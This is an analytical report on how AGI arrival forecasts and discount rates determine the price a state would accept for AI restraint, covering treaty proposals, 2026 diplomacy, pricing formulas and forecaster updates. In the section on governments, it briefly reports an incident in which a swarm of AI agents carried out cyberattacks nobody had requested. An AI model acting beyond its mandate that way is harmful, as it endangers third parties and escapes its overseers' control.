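# How AGI timeline beliefs and discount rates change the price of AI restraint

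## What a state gives up and what it might be offered

AI restraint is a state's commitment not to develop frontier AI beyond an agreed limit, either temporarily or permanently. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist or are being built at a given time, most of which are built by companies in the United States and China. Proposals for restraint usually concern the future development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily important cognitive work. A state with its own AGI could expect faster growth, stronger armed forces and less dependence on foreign suppliers. A state that promises restraint gives up its chance at these benefits, so it will presumably want something in return.

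The least a state would accept in return for restraint is its reservation price, a term economists use for any seller. Suppose a woman owns an empty plot next to a future railway station, and the owner of a café across the road offers her money never to open one herself. The plot earns her nothing today, so she would be giving up the chance of a good business once the trains run. The least she would take depends on when she expects the station to open, how strongly she prefers money now to money later, and whether she could build a café before her rival has all the customers. The most he would pay depends on what her absence is worth to him. Say her minimum is $40,000. They can settle anywhere between that and his maximum if he would pay up to $60,000, but if his limit is $30,000, no amount of negotiating will produce a deal.

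The plot owner stands for a latecomer, a state that would need years of investment to reach the frontier of AI development. The café stands for a leading state, which is already there, and the opening of the station stands for the arrival of AGI. The comparison fails in two ways. The station will open whatever the two neighbours agree, but AGI arrives only if somebody builds it, so a wide enough agreement can postpone it. Also, nobody fears that the station will kill the whole town, while many supporters of restraint fear something like that from very advanced AI. A government that shares their fear gains from restraint even without being paid, so its reservation price could be low or even negative, provided its rivals stop too.

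The price a state would accept for restraint and the amount others would offer need to be considered separately because the same news can change both. If a latecomer becomes less likely to reach the frontier, it has less to give up, so its price falls. But other states also have less reason to pay, since a country that cannot build frontier AI does not threaten them. A deal becomes easier only if the price falls faster than the offer. The threat of sanctions also lowers a state's price because it makes refusal worth less.

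### What the main proposals would exchange

The most restrictive of the prominent proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China that would restrain every state, the two leaders included. Their main concern is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They would stop development earlier than that, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. (Their AGI performs at human level across all cognitive domains, a somewhat stricter test than the definition above.)

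Scher and colleagues would limit training, the computation that produces an AI model, which engineers measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is lower than the compute used to train systems that already existed when they wrote, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also restrict research that advances towards ASI and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

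In return for restraint, states that join could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Holdouts could face economic sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects. The restraint would last until developers can build ASI safely, which could be "potentially decades" according to the draft.

Those inducements are small for such a large sacrifice, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI and forgoing useful capabilities. They rely more on the danger of AI than on inducements to persuade states, and expect most to sign once they understand the risk, with benefits and sanctions for the reluctant. A government that puts the risk close to zero would think the agreement asks it to give up a great deal for very little.

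They also explain why restraint in third countries matters. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from ASI. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, at least a few states outside the leading pair could ask for something in return for restraint.

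*AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a looser bargain. The forecasting group recommends the deal but does not expect governments to adopt it. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

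*Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a co-author of the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, describes how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause for some years at systems about as capable as the best human minds, and use those systems to work on making stronger ones safe. The restraint lasts roughly a decade, partly because the author expects a much longer deal to collapse.

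A latecomer would give up less under Plan A than under the MIRI draft. It would lose the right to develop frontier AI secretly or at its own speed, but its companies could help build the resulting systems and it could use them. States that follow the rules would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth that AI generates. The essay calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. On that view, most states have a reservation price near zero, and what they receive is closer to a gift than a payment. This is hard to reconcile with the MIRI estimate of a couple of years. Both can be right only if very few countries count as the "next closest actor", or if the leading pair can stop them without compensating them.

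China's motive in Plan A depends on a forecast. The essay gives Beijing the same worries about AI as Washington, and one more reason to sign, which is that China is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. A state in that position might accept restraint in return for its rival's restraint alone.

The research on benefit sharing is more specific about what a state could be offered. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis), a summary of a longer report from the research organisation GovAI, sorts the possibilities into resources for developing AI (computing power, data, training for engineers), access to finished systems, and money from the proceeds. States might share for several reasons, including economic development in poorer countries, but two bear directly on restraint. A leading state could offer access in exchange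 for adherence to common safety standards. Sharing could also reduce what a country expects to lose if it comes second in an AI race, so a state that will receive part of the gains whoever wins gives up less when it stops competing.

Each possible inducement has a weakness. Clare and colleagues point out that many AI benefits already spread through markets, with free downloads and falling prices, and a government has no reason to give up its AI programme for something it can get anyway. Shared computing power could help a recipient build the kind of system the agreement forbids. Access to another country's AI creates dependence, which the supplier could later exploit. Money leaves the recipient the most freedom, but it does little for a government that wants a say over the technology.

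Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, that would regulate their own AI developers for safety and prevent the spread of high-risk capabilities. Members would share benefits to compensate for the burden of regulation. This is a much lighter form of restraint than a halt. Neither O'Keefe's sketch nor the GovAI work depends on a fixed term; presumably members would receive benefits for as long as they followed the rules. Any estimate of the price of restraint therefore has to specify the kind of restraint, since a ban that may last decades and a set of safety rules require very different sacrifices.

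### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The idea of slowing AI reached heads of government in September 2026, and it came from AI companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of agents in an incident at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He did not ask for a halt, but argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

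Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, though Karpf himself doubts that the industry should police itself. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development.

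The two governments that mattered most were unreceptive. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering" on 14 September. The same day, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!"

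Amodei wanted both countries to accept a speed limit while the United States kept withholding advanced chips from China, which partly explains the first reaction. Forlini quotes Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, who saw an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead" as the gap between Chinese and American models shrank. Babic and the essay on Plan A start from opposite forecasts. A country that expects to fall further behind gains from a freeze, while one that expects to close the gap loses and would want compensation. Singer thinks Beijing's refusal reflects geopolitics and may well change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

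Trump and Xi Jinping then met twice in two months. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The AI item in the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains nothing more. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

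Trump preferred voluntary measures at home. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Around the same time he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Xi and Trump used friendlier language at their second meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump spoke of cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China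 Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also said that day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the most concrete result a day later, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Xinhua report does not mention this agreement. By late November, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent said the agreement did not affect the competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese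 entities rent in overseas data centres.

Nothing in these announcements limits how capable an AI either country may build, and neither country offered the other anything for holding back. Chip controls are an attempt to slow China without its consent, which is close to the opposite of offering it something in return for restraint. The companies also support only limited restraint. In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits instead. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that the company is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are a real sacrifice for a company in a close race,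 but they last weeks or months, while the restraint envisaged in the MIRI draft would last decades.

No state has yet been paid to forgo frontier AI, so the prices in later sections are estimates from models and analogies, with no actual deals to check them against.

### Why the arrival date pulls the price both ways

The sooner a leading state expects AGI, the more it generally gives up by accepting restraint, but this is not always true for a latecomer.

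Suppose one state is at the AI frontier, another would need five years to get there, and having its own AGI would be worth 100 units to either state on the day it arrives. If both expect AGI in three years, the leading state would give up a large, near-term benefit by promising restraint. The other state could not be ready in time, so it would give up almost nothing by making the same promise, and others would have little reason to offer it anything in return.

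If AGI is instead expected in thirty years, the latecomer has ample time to catch up and a real prize to give up. But a government that cares more about the present than the future gives such a distant prize little weight, and may accept a small payment for its promise. Twenty-five years later, the payment is long spent and AGI is only five years away. The prize now looks large, which makes the promise harder to keep, and the government that has to keep it is probably not the one that signed.

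## Calculating the price from an arrival date and a discount rate

The first calculation isolates the effect of time on the value of the leading state's prize of 100 units. It assumes that the state is certain to have AGI as soon as anyone could, and that the work costs nothing and endangers nobody. The state's reservation price for permanent restraint is then what 100 units on the day of arrival are worth to it today.

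If a prize of value V is known to arrive in T years, ordinary discounting makes it worth V × e^(−rT) today, where r is the yearly discount rate and e is about 2.718. At a discount rate of 3%, 100 units arriving in ten years are worth about 74 today, because 74 units invested at 3% would grow to 100 by then. At 10%, they are worth about 37.

### When nobody knows the date

In practice the state has a forecast, with some probability for each possible date. The simplest forecast has a constant arrival rate, λ, which is the chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If the median arrival time is m years, λ is 0.693 divided by m (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), so a median of ten years means a rate of about 6.9% a year. The prize is then worth

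V × λ / (λ + r).

A discount rate of 3% lowers the value of a future prize as much as a 3% yearly chance that the prize vanishes before anyone collects it. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) models delayed rewards in this way, with a small chance of loss at every step. If AGI arrives at a rate of 6.9% a year and the prize vanishes at a rate of 3% a year, the chance that AGI comes first is 6.9 out of 9.9, or about 70%, so a prize of 100 units is worth about 70 units today.

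Algebra gives the same answer. If P is today's value, each year of waiting brings a chance λ of exchanging P for V, for an expected gain of λ(V − P). The state is willing to wait only if this gain matches the return it demands on something worth P, which is rP. Setting λ(V − P) equal to rP and solving for P gives P = λV/(r + λ).

A constant rate is a strong assumption because it means the forecaster learns nothing from years without AGI. If the median arrival date is ten years away today and ten years pass without AGI, the median is still ten years away. A constant rate also spreads the possible dates widely. With a median of ten years, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives within about 18 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 33 years.

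Economists have assumed random arrival of this kind since the first models of patent races around 1980, according to *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024). The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes the same assumption in a model where two countries decide in each round how fast to develop AI. It lists the assumption as one of the model's limitations, because the chance of AGI could rise as research accumulates.

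### The leading state's price

These are the leading state's prices for three forecasts and two discount rates. Like all the figures in the example, they are illustrative.

| Median arrival time | Arrival rate (λ) | Price at r = 3% | Price at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% a year | 92 | 78 |
| 10 years | 6.9% a year | 70 | 41 |
| 25 years | 2.8% a year | 48 | 22 |

The discount rate affects the price much more when AGI is far away than when it is near. Raising it from 3% to 10% lowers the price by about 16% if the median is two years, but by 55% if the median is 25 years. The effect depends on the size of r relative to the arrival rate λ, and a two-year median implies a λ of about 35% a year, which is much larger than any plausible discount rate. Negotiators who all expect AGI within a few years can therefore skip the argument about discounting. If they expect it in a generation,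 their choice of discount rate could change the price by more than half.

The table also assumes that the leading state is certain to get the prize once AGI is possible. Many drugs fail before approval, so *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) multiplies a drug's value at approval by its chance of approval and by a discount factor for the wait. Similarly, a state with a 60% chance of building its own AGI would multiply each price in the table by 0.6, provided that losing the race would leave it no worse off than restraint. A latecomer needs a different formula because its chance of building AGI depends on the arrival date.

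A state may prefer a yearly fee to a lump sum. If the fee runs forever and the deal is certain to last, the fee that equals a lump sum P is r × P, just as a sum in the bank yields its interest every year. With a median of ten years, the lump sum of 70 at a 3% discount rate becomes 2.1 units a year, and the lump sum of 41 at 10% becomes 4.1 units a year. So the impatient state accepts less money at once but demands almost twice as much per year. A patient payer should notice the difference: at its own discount rate of 3%, a promise of 4.1 units a year forever costs it about 136 units today, which is more than the whole prize and over three times the lump sum. (A deal that might collapse needs a different fee, because the payments could stop and the state could start racing again.)

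### Subtracting saved spending and avoided harm

A state that stops racing to build AGI saves money and may also avoid a disaster. Both lower the price it would ask for restraint. The calculation so far has left them out by assuming that AGI is free to build and safe.

Suppose the leading state spends 1 unit a year on reaching AGI and would stop spending once AGI arrived. With a median arrival time of ten years and a discount rate of 3%, the expected saving from halting now is worth 1 / (λ + r), or about 10 units today, which lowers the price from 70 to 60. Only net spending counts towards this saving, so a state whose AI industry already pays for itself saves nothing by halting it. Abraham and colleagues include the returns that countries earn from incremental progress before AGI.

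Now suppose the government also believes that a race has a 5% probability of ending in catastrophe, in which it would lose 1,000 units, including the prize. The expected harm is 50 units when AGI arrives, or about 35 units discounted to today. If restraint would prevent all of this harm, the price falls to 25 units. At a 10% probability, the expected harm today is 70 units and the price is −10, so the government would pay up to 10 units for a mutual halt.

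In general, with yearly spending c and expected harm D on the day of arrival, the price is

(λ × (V − D) − c) / (λ + r).

The price becomes negative when D exceeds V − c/λ, which is about 86 units in the example, or a probability of catastrophe of about 8.6%. The discount rate does not appear in that condition, so a patient and an impatient government with the same forecast and fears would agree on whether to ask for money or offer it, and would differ only on the amount. This holds as long as the harm would come at the same time as the benefits. If the harm came decades later, an impatient government would discount it more heavily and continue to ask for money.

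*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through a case in which both governments have a negative price. The two states choose between racing and a temporary pause. If both race, each gets a payoff of 1.0, and if both pause, each gets 2.5. Of the 1.5 gain, 0.9 comes from a lower probability of catastrophe (10% instead of 40%) and 0.6 from saved development costs. Neither state needs compensation, and both would still benefit after spending part of the gain on inspections. These numbers are also illustrative, and they make the deal look better in one respect, because the pause leaves each state's expected share of control over AGI unchanged. A state that signed a permanent ban would have to subtract the value of that share from its gain.

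At the other extreme, a government may think catastrophe very unlikely. In the discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post, its author noted that both sides may then prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, if they would gain more by winning than they would lose by losing. Their prices for restraint would stay positive even under an agreement that bound everyone.

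### Whether a shared catastrophe counts

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) raises a serious objection to subtracting avoided harm. It argues that a catastrophe that would strike everyone, however terrible, does not affect a state's decision to race. The paper uses real-options theory, the branch of finance that deals with the timing of irreversible investments.

In Tan's model, either of two states can deploy AGI first. Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case the first state to deploy gains 100 units and the other gains nothing. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000 units. Deploying also uses up 10 units. A state's expected payoff is then 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 if it deploys first and −200 if its rival does, so deploying first is better by 70 units. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the payoffs would be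 −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying first would still be better by 70 units.

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when the state compares them. In this example, a state would deploy first for any prize above 12.5 units, although it can expect a net gain only if the prize exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

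The objection is sound for a state asked to stop alone. Its rival would carry on and the danger would remain, so the state would want 70 units in compensation however much it feared AGI. Under a binding mutual agreement, neither state deploys and both get zero. Without one, if each is equally likely to be first, each can expect the average of −130 and −200, which is −165. The catastrophe no longer cancels out, because it appears on only one side of the comparison. Each state would therefore pay up to 165 units for the agreement, and up to 1,965 if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

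Tan's equations allow for this. When Tan adds the two states' payoffs, as a planner responsible for both would, the loss from ruin re-enters the calculation and counts twice. Tan also accepts that a state would go back to weighing gains against losses if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. But Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail, because each state would still have an incentive to go first, and fears a final race if a state sees that it is about to lose. One remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the runner-up would have to receive about 49% of it before the leader waited as long as the planner would.

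So the price is negative only if the agreement is binding, and a signature alone may not make it so. If a government suspects its rival of cheating, the first comparison applies again, and it would need 70 units to pause. The price also changes sign in Gan's payoffs. A state that pauses while its rival races gets 0.6 instead of 1.0, so it would need at least 0.4 to pause alone, but it would give up to 1.5 for both to pause.

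Other models give the same result. In the RAND model, both countries suffer a shared harm if either accelerates. If the rival is accelerating, a country will suffer that harm whatever it does, so it is better off accelerating too. If the rival is holding back, the country's own acceleration would cause the harm, so mutual restraint is stable if the shared harm exceeds the expected gain from a better chance of being first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies and finds that when the risk is high relative to the profit from further progress, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The paper mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too.

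The cancellation is exact only if the rival would build an equally dangerous AGI anyway. It is partial in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where each of three competing companies counts a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A leading state may also reduce the danger considerably by stopping alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. A mutual pause can last longer, because the follower would overtake a leader that stopped alone for more than a year. Two years of mutual restraint lower the probability to 7%. These results depend heavily on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes. If each country's project stays dangerous until that country finishes, the two-year pause leaves the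 probability at 79%.

Some harms do not cancel. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that restraint would benefit the United States by making a preventive war less likely. An American AGI project creates the risk of an attack meant to stop it, so the United States could avoid that risk by stopping alone. It should therefore subtract this harm from its price of restraint whether or not other countries also stop.

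Fear can also raise the price. If a government thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, letting the rival go first adds 50 units of expected harm in the example. The government would then want 120 units to stop alone instead of 70. Tan calls the extra amount a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. A government that greatly fears AI but trusts its own engineers could therefore demand the highest price to stop first, and also be among the most eager to sign an agreement under which everyone stops.

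### Common mistakes

The largest source of error is probably the estimate of the prize. Gan says that no evidence guides the model's values for survival and control. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The upper figure is about 50% higher than the lower one, and neither measures the value of AGI to a single state. Some writers describe the prize as permanent dominance, which can lead people to treat it as infinite. An infinite prize makes every price in the table infinite, and if the loss from catastrophe is also infinite, the difference between them is undefined. For any finite prize, the table still gives the price as a percentage of the prize, which is enough to compare forecasts and discount rates.

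A state's spending on AGI gives a rough lower bound on how much it values getting it. A government that expects AGI in ten years and spends $100 billion a year purely to get it must value AGI at $1.4 trillion or more for the spending to be worthwhile.

Counting benefits that the state would receive even if it signed also makes the prize too large. *Distributional Competition* (2026) points out that a firm in a patent race values the whole patent, while society gains only from having the discovery earlier. Similarly, a state should count only what it would lose by signing. If an agreement like Plan A gave it access to shared AI worth 40 units on the day of arrival, the prize would be 60, and the price at a ten-year median and a 3% discount rate would fall from 70 to 42.

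Double counting is harder to spot. In the RAND model, the first-mover's payoff is a present value, already "discounted and adjusted for uncertainty". Using such a figure of 70 as V in the formula would discount it twice and give 49. A government also double counts if it adds two percentage points to its discount rate because AI might destroy everything, and then subtracts the expected harm from that same disaster. The higher rate alone lowers the price from 70 to 58. It is safer to use the discount rate only for impatience and enter each risk once, separately.

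The last mistake is to replace a forecast with a single date. Suppose a government thinks AGI will arrive in either 2 or 48 years, with equal probability. The average is 25 years, and at a discount rate of 10% a prize due in exactly 25 years is worth 8 units. The prize is actually worth 41 units, almost all of it from the chance of early arrival. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) explains that, under standard discounting, a prize with an uncertain date is always worth more than the same prize on the average date. People do not reliably choose that way. In one experiment the paper describes, only 2.9% of participants preferred the uncertain date in all five choices. A finance minister who judges the price by instinct may therefore reach a different figure from the one the ministry calculates.

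A median can also give the wrong price. Suppose half of a government's advisers use an arrival rate with a median of 2 years and the other half use one with a median of 25. Their combined median is about 5.6 years. At a discount rate of 3%, a constant arrival rate with that median gives a price of 80. The correct price is 70, the average of the 92 and 48 that the two forecasts give separately. If five years pass without AGI, the longer forecast will look more credible, and the price will fall to about 55.

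## Choosing an arrival forecast for each state

The arrival rate in the formula should reflect the government's own beliefs, because its reservation price depends on them whether or not they are correct. A government that expects AGI in 2050 will accept a low price for restraint even if AGI is two years away. But hardly any government has published a date, so an analyst has to start with forecasts from researchers and professional forecasters, then judge which forecasts the government seems to share.

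### Which milestone the date refers to

Forecasters attach dates to quite different achievements. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, uses several such milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an "Automated Coder" as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

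*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) sorts definitions of AGI by what the AI can do as well as people: AI research, science in general, all cognitive work, or all work including physical labour. It suggests that AI could reach these levels in that order, because progress is fastest where computers can easily check success. Estimating the price of restraint requires a date for when AI can do all cognitive work, since the prize in the running example is the value of AGI in that sense. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest match among the AI Futures milestones. The date for the Automated Coder is too early, although a government that mainly wants cyberweapons might count part of its prize from that date.

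The date when all labour is automated is much too late to use as the arrival date. A 2023 survey led by Katja Grace asked thousands of AI researchers when AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans, and the median answer was 2047, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) gives the median as 2116 when the survey asked about automating all occupations instead. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the answers should differ by 69 years. Perhaps some respondents thought people would still want humans in certain jobs, such as the priesthood, or perhaps they didn't think carefully about the question. At a discount rate of 3%, a leading state that used 2116 would put its price at 20 units instead of 52.

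### What forecasters expected in 2026

As of February 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Its definition of AGI requires general robotic abilities, which probably makes these dates too late for this report. But 80,000 Hours points out that the definition does not require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

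The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that wave, AGI means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

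*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, but the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. If the public also expects AGI later than experts do, a government that listens to its voters may assume a later date than one that listens to its advisers.

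The AI Futures Project expects AGI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the authors predict that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Method | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
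| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Model and judgement | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Model and judgement | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Trend extrapolation, model and judgement | Some time in 2027 |
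| Expert panel: experts | April–May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | Survey | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | Survey | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel: public | April–May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks only | Survey | 2037 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI with robotics | Combined individual forecasts | 2033 |
| Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | Most economically useful cognitive work | Literature review | None; 2030 to 2040 is plausible |

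The gap between the expert panel and the AI Futures Project mostly reflects disagreement about the speed of progress, not different definitions. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match the best human experts, which is a harder test of skill than the panel's, yet its forecast date is about two decades earlier. The panel's conditions on cost and agreement would add some delay, but surely not twenty years.

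The panel's forecasts are also older, and even in the spring they probably underestimated the pace of progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

The AI Futures forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This is close to the right assumption for pricing restraint, because the price compares an agreement with what would happen otherwise. The assumed pace is slightly too fast, since company delays and national laws could slow development even without an agreement.

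### How far one group's forecast moved

The AI Futures Project's frequent public revisions give a fair idea of how stable an arrival forecast is. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, which was the authors' most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose dates are usually the earliest in the group, moved his median for the start of very rapid AI progress from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

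In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before full automation. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

By April 2026 these medians had moved earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New models could complete longer software tasks than expected, and METR had improved the test that measures this. The forecasters now thought the length of task AI could manage was doubling about every four months, where they had assumed five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length that would count as full automation from three years of human work to one, because one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed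 him.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would mean working at 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. A fuller model and estimates based on company revenue and task length gave similar dates, and his overall median moved to November 2027.

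The November revision came less than three months later, prompted mainly by a report from METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic with access to internal data. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

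Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it has been historically. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of reaching that pace by November was less than 4%. In the same forecast he had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, but now all the authors expected one in 2027.

One report may not have justified so large a revision. METR itself describes the 80% as a guess, and the public version leaves out the evidence that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were unlikely to affect the main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in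 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that much of the evidence had been available for months, and that many people were therefore updating late.

Other forecasters moved in a similar pattern. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares well-known researchers who have published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone. Several moved their dates later during 2025 and only one moved his earlier, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. This pattern is not a reason to expect the next revision to be earlier too, because a forecaster who expects to revise in a known direction should do so now.

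### What governments appear to believe

A government may say when it expects AGI, or an observer may infer this from the government's actions, but both kinds of evidence are poor. Intelligence agencies may well have estimates of the arrival date, but they seldom publish them, and a public statement can also be a bargaining position.

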